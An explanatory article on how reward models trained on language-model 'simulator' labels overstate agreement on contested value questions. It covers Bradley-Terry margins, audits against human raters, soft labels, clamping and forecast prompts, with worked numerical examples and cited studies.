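# Reward models that mistake a simulator's certainty for human agreement

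## Labels, rewards and two kinds of probability

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores in training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model learns to score from many thousands of comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater is now often another language model, here called a simulator, that takes the place of a human. Simulators tend to answer one way nearly every time, even where people disagree, so a reward model trained on their picks can end up scoring answers to a contested question of values as if everyone gave the same answer.

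### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In the first, developers train a pretrained language model further on good answers that people have written. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but good answers are expensive to write, and there is seldom one correct way to be tactful or harmless. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so in the second stage people compare answers, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. In the third, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

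Liu and Shi's survey gives an example of a single comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record consists of the prompt, the two answers and that preference, so it doesn't show how many other people would have made the same choice.

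To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a part that produces a single number. Nobody tells it what number an answer deserves, because the data hold only wins and losses. Some rule has to connect scores to wins, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this rule the probability p that people prefer A to B depends only on the margin, meaning the score of A minus the score of B:

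p = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Solving the formula for the margin gives the inverse, which tells us what margin belongs to a given probability:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a margin of 0, and each further point of margin multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to both leaves the odds unchanged. An auditor who wants to know what a reward model has learned about a pair therefore has to look at the margin, not either score alone. The formula also has no term for who is choosing. As Liu and colleagues point out, using it in this form assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

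The policy then trains on the scores to maximize the expected reward minus beta times the divergence from a reference model. The expected reward is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The reference model is the one the policy started from, usually the model that came out of the first stage. The divergence (in full, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's. Beta sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so the reward dominates when beta is small. Developers include this penalty because reward models have flaws, and an unrestrained policy can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. People's preferences reach the policy at this stage only through the scores. If the scores misrepresent how people's preferences divide, the penalty does not correct the error, because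 it only pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

### Why simulators replaced many human raters

The main reasons to use a simulator instead of human raters are that it costs less and returns labels faster. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of both kinds of label for a task in which the rater picks the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. At 2023 prices, a comparison by GPT-4 cost about $0.06, including a second query with the summaries in swapped order. A comparison by a human rater on Google Cloud's annotation service cost about $0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human raters and setting up the simulator, but the gap is roughly tenfold, so the simulator would probably still be cheaper with those costs included.

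The cheap labels did not obviously make the policy worse, either. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022 together with Constitutional AI, the reward model learns from the simulator's labels. Human evaluators compared summaries from an RLAIF policy with summaries from one trained with human comparisons, and they preferred each policy's summaries half the time.

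This result gives developers a strong reason to switch, but it comes from summaries, and people largely agree on what makes a summary good. Lee and Phatale's evaluators ranked answers with a concordance of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result is weak evidence about prompts where people want different things from an answer.

### A contested pair and an agreed pair

Two invented pairs of answers illustrate the difficulty. In the contested pair, the prompt asks whether grown children have a duty to look after their ageing parents themselves. Answer A argues that they do, and answer B argues that they do not. Both are clear, polite and about the same length. Of 100 people, 60 prefer A. In the agreed pair, the prompt asks what 20 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit. Answer A correctly gives 68, and answer B gives 52. Of 100 people, 98 prefer A.

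The simulator picks A 98 times in 100 on both pairs, so its certainty (the probability it gives to the answer it picks most, or how often it repeats that answer) is 98% for each. But the human share, the fraction of the population that prefers A, is 60% for one pair and 98% for the other. The inverse formula turns these percentages into margins.

| | Human share for A | Simulator's certainty | Margin from the human share | Margin from the simulator's certainty |
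|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pair | 60% | 98% | 0.41 | 3.89 |
| Agreed pair | 98% | 98% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

A reward model that reproduces the simulator's 98% is correct about the temperature, but its margin on the question about parents is more than nine times too large. False consensus here means a margin much larger than the human share warrants. In psychology, the false consensus effect is the tendency of people who make a choice to think it is more common than people who chose otherwise do. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) demonstrated this tendency.

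A simulator this one-sided is plausible. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four language models of the time four everyday dilemmas from Ross and Greene's study, and had each model answer as 40 invented students. They ran the models at temperature zero, which removes random variation, so only the students' identities could make the answers differ. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dilemma, all 40 answers were the same. Among the Stanford undergraduates who had faced the same dilemmas in the 1970s, the larger side never had more than 80%. More recently, in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) similarly found that simulated participants' policy preferences had between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance of real people's in their main comparisons.

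### Confidence, forecast and head count

"The probability that A beats B is 98%" can mean at least three things, and people write all of them the same way.

It can mean the simulator's confidence that A is the better answer. On the contested pair, that is confidence in a view about what children owe their parents, and a judge can hold such a view firmly while knowing that many people reject it. It can also mean the simulator's forecast that most people prefer A, or the human share, which is the proportion of people who prefer A. Only the confidence and the forecast describe how sure a judge is, either about the answers or about the majority.

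*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines that head count as the chance that a rater drawn at random from a population prefers a given one of the two answers. The definition is useful because it requires naming the population. Undergraduates in California and pensioners in Seoul may well divide differently over the duty to parents, in which case the same two answers have a different human share in each group.

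The forecast is particularly easy to mistake for the share, because a forecast can be very good and still leave the share uncertain. Suppose 100 people, drawn at random from a large population, split 60 to 40 for A. Someone who initially treated every possible share as equally likely should now be about 98% sure that a majority of the population prefers A. The simulator's 98% on the contested pair might therefore be a sensible forecast, but nobody could tell from that number alone whether 40 in 100 people prefer B or only 2 in 100.

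The usual check on a simulator does not measure the size of the minority either. To calculate what they call AI labeler alignment, Lee and colleagues rounded the simulator's probabilities for the two answers (say 0.6 and 0.4) to 1 and 0, then counted how often the result matched the human rater's choice. If one simulator puts A at 98% on the contested pair and another puts it at 60%, both choose A after rounding, both agree with 60 raters in 100, and both get the same score. No simulator can do better on this pair, since 40 raters in 100 disagree with A. For the summarization task, Lee's team also kept only comparisons in which the human rater had a high-confidence preference. That is reasonable for finding a good prompt for the simulator, but it tends to remove the close calls, where the simulator's confidence is most likely to differ from the share of raters who agree with it. On something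 like the agreed pair, all three quantities are near 98%, so no test could distinguish them.

Li's team want a judge that can distinguish between questions that split raters 50/50, questions that split them 80/20, and questions whose answer is certain. They argue that a single verdict cannot do this because it reduces the raters' distribution to one answer, typically the majority's choice. They also argue that one generally cannot recover the distribution from the model's internal probabilities or its votes over repeated runs, because nobody trained those numbers to match the share of raters who chose each answer.

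In one dilemma from Choi and Hong's experiment, GPT-4's choices differed from its estimates of what most people would choose. A driver gets a speeding ticket that lists the correct speed but gets details such as the weather and the location badly wrong. The driver can either pay $20 by mail or go to court. GPT-4 chose court under all 40 identities. In separate prompts, the experimenters assigned it each option in turn, as if it had chosen that one, and asked what percentage of people would agree. On average, its estimates implied that 62.5% of people would pay the fine when its assigned choice was to pay, and that 60% would pay when its assigned choice was court. Among the 80 students who answered this question for Ross and colleagues, 54% chose court and 46% chose to pay.

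It would be a mistake to mark GPT-4's forecast wrong on this evidence. Choi's question was about the general public, and Stanford students half a century ago are a different population. What does hold up is the gap inside GPT-4, between a choice that never varied and an estimate of roughly 60/40 the other way. Anyone who had used the 40 verdicts as a measure of public opinion would have recorded unanimity for the side that the model itself expected to lose. (This is also a small hint that asking a simulator for the share gets a different number from asking it to choose. Whether the number is any good has to be checked against people.)

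### Disagreement is not a shortage of data

An estimate of the human share can be uncertain because too few people have answered. If 10 people judge the contested pair, the share among them will typically miss the true 60% by about 15 percentage points. The typical miss falls to about 5 points with 100 people and 1.5 with 1,000. Li and colleagues state the general rule that the average of m raters' votes is an unbiased estimate of the share, with a variance that falls as 1/m.

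Adding raters reduces the uncertainty about the share but not the disagreement among raters. The estimate approaches 60%, the matching margin settles at 0.41 instead of continuing to grow, and the next rater's choice stays about as hard to predict. A developer who sees a small margin and orders more labels in the hope of a clearer winner will, on this pair, only get a more precise estimate of that small margin.

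Scarce data can also hide disagreement. Three raters will all agree about the contested pair 28% of the time by chance, and a single rater can't show any disagreement. Li's team says that most existing datasets have too few raters per comparison to give a reliable share.

Some of the disagreement among human raters is carelessness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on how raters differ, separates systematic variation, which comes from such things as values or background and which a model could learn, from random variation such as slips. It cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four annotation tasks. If slips are independent and each choice has two options, a 25% rate of self-contradiction means that about 15% of individual choices are slips. If 98% of raters truly preferred one option,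 about 84% would then choose it. Adding raters would not correct this large distortion, but it is still too small to turn near-unanimity into a 60/40 split. Asking the same people the same question twice gives a direct estimate of how much of a split is noise.

More verdicts from the simulator are no substitute for more raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) distinguishes variation in one fixed model's repeated choices from variation across a human population outside the model. Going from 98 verdicts for A out of 100 to 9,800 out of 10,000 narrows our estimate of the simulator's rate from within a point or two to within a fraction of a point. But all of these verdicts, including the dissenting ones, come from the same model, so they don't include the judgments of the 40 people who prefer B.

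## Checking how much human disagreement the simulator leaves out

A developer can only find out how many people prefer B by asking them. An audit compares their votes on a sample of pairs with the simulator's answers on the same pairs. A careless comparison can make a bad simulator look good, even though the arithmetic is simple.

### Running the audit

The auditor first names a population, such as adults in the countries where the product is sold, and recruits raters from it. The response pairs they judge should be a random sample of those the simulator will label, plus an extra batch about values, because ordinary chat data contain few prompts about values.

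Four raters per pair are too few to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. All four choose the same answer with probability 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or 16%, on the contested pair, and 92% on the agreed pair. An auditor who labels a pair contested whenever any rater dissents will therefore miss about one contested pair in six and wrongly flag one agreed pair in thirteen. The false flags matter when contested pairs are rare. If a tenth of the pairs are contested, 45% of the flagged pairs are agreed ones.

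The auditor does much better with ten raters. By flagging a pair only when at least two of the ten take the minority side, the auditor catches 95% of pairs like the contested one and wrongly flags under 2% of pairs like the agreed one. Measuring the share itself takes more votes. With 100 raters, the standard error is about 5 points, so the estimate for the contested pair will usually land between 50% and 70%. That easily rules out 98% but only just rules out an even split.

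A sensible plan is to buy ten votes on each of, say, 200 pairs, and then 90 more on each pair that is split. If 40 pairs are split, that makes 5,600 votes, which would cost about $3,750 at the $0.67 per comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated for summaries.

A developer who only wants the average level of disagreement needs fewer votes per pair. Two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the human share. That is 48% on the contested pair and 4% on the agreed pair. Two votes on each of 1,000 pairs estimate the average disagreement to within one or two percentage points, but they can't show which pairs are contested.

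The auditor then runs the simulator with the exact model version, prompt and settings that will produce the labels. Every pair should appear in both orders, A first and B first. The auditor should count how often the simulator's choice changes with the order and report that count separately, because pooling the two orders can hide a bias toward whichever answer comes first. A simulator that always picks the first answer will choose A half the time in the pooled results. That is closer to the 60/40 human split than a steady 98% is, but it results from the order of the answers and isn't evidence of what anyone prefers.

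Finally, the auditor compares the variance of the votes as well as the winner. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance is A's share of the votes times B's share.

| | Contested pair: people | Contested pair: simulator | Agreed pair: people | Agreed pair: simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | A | A | A | A |
| Share choosing A | 60% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Variance of the votes | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

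The simulator's majority verdict matches the human one on both pairs, but on the contested pair the majority shares differ by 38 percentage points and the simulator reproduces only about 8% of the human variance.

### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

The study in which Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found so little variance among simulated participants comes close to this design. They took data from online civic platforms where people repeatedly chose between two policy proposals, and kept 20 choices each from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. For every choice, they gave a language model the two proposals and the person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and required it to answer A or B. They ran nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the Chilean choices at three temperatures, and three of the nine on the French and Brazilian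 choices.

To measure the spread of preferences, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted two-dimensional maps that position people and proposals so as to predict people's choices. They fitted one map to the real participants and another to the simulated ones, aligned the maps using the proposals, and compared how widely the participants were spread. The simulated participants had 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil and 8.6% to 10.5% in France. They also refitted the maps from 30 random starting points for three models in each country, and the simulated spread was smaller than the human spread in all 270 comparisons.

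A model that gave everyone the popular answer would lose the variation but still match many individual choices. In Chile, the language models matched the real person's choice only 51% to 57% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. On a held-out set of Chilean choices, they matched 53% to 61%, while a Bradley-Terry model that used only each proposal's popularity matched 68%. Agreement was higher in France and Brazil, at 57% to 69%, but people there chose between different proposals. The two running examples assume that the simulator favors the majority's answer, but a real simulator may be 98% certain of the answer that most people reject.

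Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 16.6% to 31.2% of the Chilean choices and 12.3% to 30.2% of the French and Brazilian ones. Random sampling can't explain these changes because the temperature was zero. A developer who shows each pair in only one order will record these position effects as preferences.

Small changes in wording also mattered. The researchers added a few words to Qwen3-32B's prompt to say which end of the political scale meant extreme left and which meant extreme right. This changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of the model's choices but raised agreement with the real people by only 3 to 4 points. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, it also cut the variance from 6.2% of the human value to 1.6%. An audit result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a developer who changes either has to run the audit again.

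The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a simulator that labels answers for a reward model. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 distinct profiles, and at temperature zero a model gives the same answer to the same pair for everyone who shares a profile. Some of the narrowing is therefore built into the design, and Fuentes-Jofre and Candia say they can't tell how much. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the study provides no evidence about the big commercial systems. The participants were volunteers, and the variance is a property of a fitted map, on which the two researchers have a pending patent application.

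Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also report a result that does not depend on the map. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the pooled choices and found that the proposals' scores were often more spread out for the simulated public than for the real one. A wider spread means larger margins between proposals, which is the error that matters for a reward model.

### Disagreement over chatbot answers

Pairs of chatbot answers may divide people less than policy proposals do, so they need separate evidence. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call one answer slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang's team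 counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which fall into the four groups of underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32%, and prompts that allowed more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in an answer, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, raters also disagreed over two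 ways of refusing a request (20%) and over safety (16%), but neither cause appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Little of this resembles a dispute about what children owe their parents. The closest example in the taxonomy is a prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one answer lists some and the other says there are none. An auditor who samples only from general chat data will therefore mostly measure preferences about length and layout. A simulator could reproduce those preferences well and still miss every disagreement over values, so the audit needs a separate set of value questions.

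Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a language model detects when people disagree. They had a judge model compare the two answers in each pair, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks chatbots. The judge could pick a winner or declare a tie.

| How people voted | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
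| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. It could declare ties, and did so much more often on pairs that most people called a tie. So it apparently detects when two answers are of similar quality, but it doesn't detect when raters clearly prefer different answers.

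The HelpSteer2 results are slightly kinder to the judge, since it named a winner less often on diverging pairs as a whole. The bottom row also rests on few pairs. Strongly diverging pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so if Zhang's team used the same 500 test pairs per dataset as for their reward models, the row covers roughly 55 and 75 pairs. A 3-point difference is then well within the noise. What the numbers do count against is a large drop in decisiveness on divisive pairs, which is what we'd expect from a judge that tracked human disagreement. (Zhang's reward models had much the same trouble on these datasets.)

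When raters split over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The votes lost on these pairs are therefore mostly those of people who wanted a refusal.

### Where models do hesitate

Two recent studies found that models answer less consistently on items that people disagree about, which seems to contradict Zhang's result. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three human coders classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. The researchers measured disagreement among the models with the same formula as above, 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of models that answered yes. In the seven studies where the human coders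 were more reliable, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

In the other study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether it follows the text of a law or the purpose behind it. Both the annotators and the models could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose that option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three annotators gave different answers.

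These results show that recent language models can identify at least some of what divides people, but they do not measure how certain a single simulator is on a question of values.

Nakamura's main result is about variation across models. Thirteen models can split nine to four on a text even if each would repeat its own answer 98 times in 100. A developer who labels data with one simulator gets one of those answers and doesn't see the split. Nakamura and colleagues also report that repeated runs of a single model can reveal ambiguity, though unevenly, and that for most models small changes to the prompt altered more answers on the texts that divided the coders than on the others.

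In the legal study, the models could express doubt by answering "Hard to Say", which a forced choice between A and B would not allow. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because with three annotators and three options, "all different" means that exactly one annotator chose "Hard to Say". A model that gives this answer agrees with that annotator and may not have detected any disagreement among the three. Adding an option also isn't enough, since Zhang's judge could declare a tie but seldom did so on the pairs that divided people.

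The source of the disagreement probably matters most. Whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat depends on the speech and on the definition of a threat, and a model has access to both. When Nakamura's team wrote clearer coding rules for one of the 14 tasks, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clearer wording would not make the 60 people and the 40 people agree on the duty to parents. Their disagreement comes from differences between the raters themselves, which a simulator can't detect from the prompt and the answers alone. Neither study asked its models value questions for comparison, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

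A panel of different models is still a cheap way to choose which pairs people should vote on. For text coding, Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample and then review the texts on which the models disagree. An audit of a simulator needs the random sample because the worst cases of false consensus are the pairs where every model picks the same answer but people disagree.

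### Careless answers and preferences made up on the spot

So far the human votes have served as the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often shouldn't, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues people's answers at one time barely correlated with their answers at another. Ghafouri's team call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from errors caused by the task itself, such as a misread question. If a 60/40 split consisted of non-attitudes, the simulator would not be leaving out anyone's considered view.

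Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart in about 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about how harmful prompts are, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. Carelessness may explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

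The team then looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't show how common either problem is, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. The team also classified cases partly by the content of the exchange, so it's not surprising that greetings were classified as non-attitudes and value-laden prompts mostly as constructed preferences.

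More worryingly for a reward model, the noise may be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. But a filter for consistency may also remove people with permissive views along with the noise, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. An auditor who filters raters should report the human share with and without the filter.

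Scores on a 100-point scale are also less stable than choices, because a rater can raise both scores by 20 points and still prefer the same answer. Ghafouri's team accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Neither answer is clearly better on the question of duty to parents, so the auditor has to test whether preferences there are stable.

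The test is to ask the same people about the same pair again, after long enough for them to forget their first answer. If 60 people have a settled preference for A and 40 for B, hardly anyone switches. If nobody has a view and each person picks A with probability 60%, then 48% give a different answer the second time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Real results will fall between 0 and 48%, and the higher the figure, the more of the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. If 12% switch, for example, these changes account for a quarter of the variance in the votes (12/48), and lasting differences between people account for the other three quarters.

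Raters would have to slip often for noise to explain the split. If 98% of people really preferred A on the contested pair, and slips in both directions were equally likely, raters would have to slip about 40% of the time to produce a 60/40 vote, and nearly half of them would change their answer when asked again. Correcting for slips at the rate Abercrombie and colleagues found raises the human share only from 60% to 64% and the margin from 0.41 to 0.58, far below the simulator's 3.89.

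The simulator's certainty would be unjustified even if a split were pure noise. If people have no preference between two answers, the right margin is near zero, so 3.89 is wrong for that pair too. The developer can drop such a pair from the training data, but should keep a pair on which people have opposite and stable views, with a label that records the split.

A constructed preference may look stable when the question is repeated with the same wording and answer order, because the same cues prompt the same choice. The auditor should therefore reword the prompt for some raters and swap the answers for others, as with the simulator. Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters read the instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently yet disagree with each other every time. To detect these differences,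 the auditor has to ask raters what they took the question to mean or look for patterns in their votes.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, take the second route for labels of safe and unsafe text. They fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels, which shows what kinds of content lead that person to call a text unsafe. They want to separate mistakes in doing the task, unclear instructions, and differences in values, because each needs a different response. Mistakes need quality control, unclear instructions need rewriting, and differences in values need a decision about whose views to include. They acknowledge that the line between unclear instructions and differing values is often blurry. For example, one published principle for AI systems asks for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood",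 and nobody can make that wording more precise without deciding whose idea of freedom or equality counts.

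## Turning the simulator's judgments into labels

An audit covers a few hundred pairs, while a reward model may train on hundreds of thousands. For nearly all of those, the developer has only the simulator's output and must turn it into a label from 0 to 1, where 1 means a clear win for A. The developer can use the simulator's verdict, the probabilities behind the verdict, or a tally of many verdicts. The developer can also ask for a forecast of how people would vote, have the simulator play different people, or poll several models. These methods estimate different quantities, and some can't give the contested pair and the agreed pair different labels.

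### Verdicts and the probabilities behind them

The simplest method is to ask the simulator which answer is better and record a 1 for the winner and a 0 for the loser. This hard label estimates only the simulator's top choice. Answer A gets a 1 in both running examples, and would also get a 1 if the simulator were only 51% certain that A was better.

A soft label keeps the simulator's probability. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lee and colleagues ended their prompt where the simulator had to write "1" or "2", took the probabilities of those two tokens, and rescaled them to add up to 1. They did this twice for each pair, swapping the answers the second time, and trained the reward model on the average. That average estimates the simulator's confidence under one particular prompt, with most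 of the effect of answer order cancelled out.

Averaging the two orders can make a position bias look like disagreement, as it can in an audit. For example, 98% with A first and 22% with A second also average to 60%. A developer should therefore store both numbers and treat a pair with a large gap as one the simulator failed to judge.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. For each of 182,831 comparisons, they showed the model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the probabilities the model assigned to the two responses as training targets. These soft labels led to much better results than 1s and 0s, though they present this as a qualitative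 finding.

Bai and colleagues suspected that soft labels worked because they were fairly well calibrated. A simulator is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. They checked calibration on comparison questions that researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a preferred answer. This check can show whether the simulator is less certain where it makes more mistakes, but not whether its certainty matches the share of people who prefer an answer. A simulator that is 80% certain on each of 100 such questions and picks the preferred answer on 80 of them is perfectly calibrated, whether people are unanimous on every question or split 60/40 on all of them.

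Later work supports keeping the probabilities, again for picking winners. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared a judge's most probable judgment with the probability-weighted average of all its possible judgments. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

### What written reasoning does to a label

Developers often have the simulator write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), because this tends to improve its choices. When the prompt was short and contained no examples, reasoning raised the agreement between Lee's simulator and human raters by just over one percentage point on each of three tasks.

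The reasoning usually ends by naming a winner, which makes the next token almost certain. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1 and that they were no longer well calibrated. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses.

To correct this, they clamped the probabilities, moving any that fell outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main results.

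Nearly all of these probabilities started out close to 0% or 100%, so clamping them to 40–60% turned them into 40% or 60%. The resulting labels show which response won but not how certain the simulator was. The benefit probably came from pushing the reward model less hard towards the winner, and it isn't evidence that 60% was a good estimate.

Another way to get a soft label is to run the reasoning many times and average the results. This estimates how often one simulator, given one prompt, picks A. Bai's team slightly improved accuracy on their test questions by averaging five samples, but Lee's team found that averaging over several sampled rationales lowered agreement with human raters. The models and tasks differed, so both results may be right, but neither team compared the averages with human shares. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that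 used the average were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Sampling wouldn't help much on the contested pair, because the simulator picks A 98 times in 100.

### Why rescaling cannot separate the two pairs

Clamping to 40–60% gives the contested pair a label of 0.60, which equals the human share. The match is a coincidence, because the agreed pair gets the same label.

| Treatment of the simulator's 98% | Label for A on both pairs | Error on the contested pair | Error on the agreed pair |
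|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1.00 | 40 points | 2 points |
| Raw probability | 0.98 | 38 points | 0 points |
| Clamp to 20–80% | 0.80 | 20 points | 18 points |
| Clamp to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0 points | 38 points |

Any rule that uses only the simulator's certainty must give these pairs the same label, because the simulator is equally certain about them. This includes temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. The simulator's 98% corresponds to log-odds of 3.89, so dividing by 9.6 lowers both the contested pair and the agreed pair to 60%.

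A developer could instead use the votes from an audit to fit a curve that converts certainty into human shares. The labels would be right on average but could still be badly wrong on individual pairs. If half the pairs at 98% were like the contested pair and half like the agreed pair, the curve would assign 79% to all of them and miss each by 19 points. If only one in ten were like the contested pair, it would assign 94%. A calibration check against human votes would look perfect, even though the contested pair's label would be 34 points too high.

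Real simulators are more certain about some judgments than others, so rescaling can recover some of the missing disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it recovers on a different task, labelling the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment, and four language models each labelled it 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers compared the models' distributions over 28 labels with the human ones, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

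| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people, before rescaling | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Correcting each label's average rate | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| Fitting a rising curve for each label | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

The best method cut the distance by 12% to 14% for three of the models. For Qwen3-8B, the two more flexible methods increased the distance. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human emotion labels from the same corpus, had a distance of 0.299 without rescaling. It may have seen some of the 2,000 comments in training, which would make its result look better than it should. The distance can't reach zero for any model, because three to five people give only a rough estimate of the human distribution.

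Higher temperatures also brought the models' distributions closer to the human ones. But a model's answers can become more varied overall without varying most on the comments people disagree about most. Inoshita and colleagues correlated the spread of each model's answers with the spread of people's answers, comment by comment. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was about 0.21 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.

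To tell the contested pair apart from the agreed pair, a developer needs a second input that differs between them. This input could come from people's votes or from asking the simulator a different question.

### Asking for a forecast

The obvious approach is to ask the simulator what percentage of people would prefer A. Its forecast can differ from its own verdict, as GPT-4's answers in the traffic-ticket dilemma suggested. The forecast is also the only output of a single simulator that directly estimates the share of people who prefer A.

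In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts in 60 prompting settings. They varied the model's size (from 8 to 671 billion parameters), how it reasoned, whether the prompt included examples, and how they obtained a distribution from it. They either asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or asked ten times which label people would most likely choose and counted the answers. They used five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions, and one, from HelpSteer2, on preferences between chatbot answers.

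Asking for the percentage came closer to the human shares than counting answers did in 92.5% of controlled comparisons on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on items with high disagreement. Counting answers was better at identifying the majority label, which makes sense because ten attempts to name the majority's choice should all give the same answer, however large the minority is.

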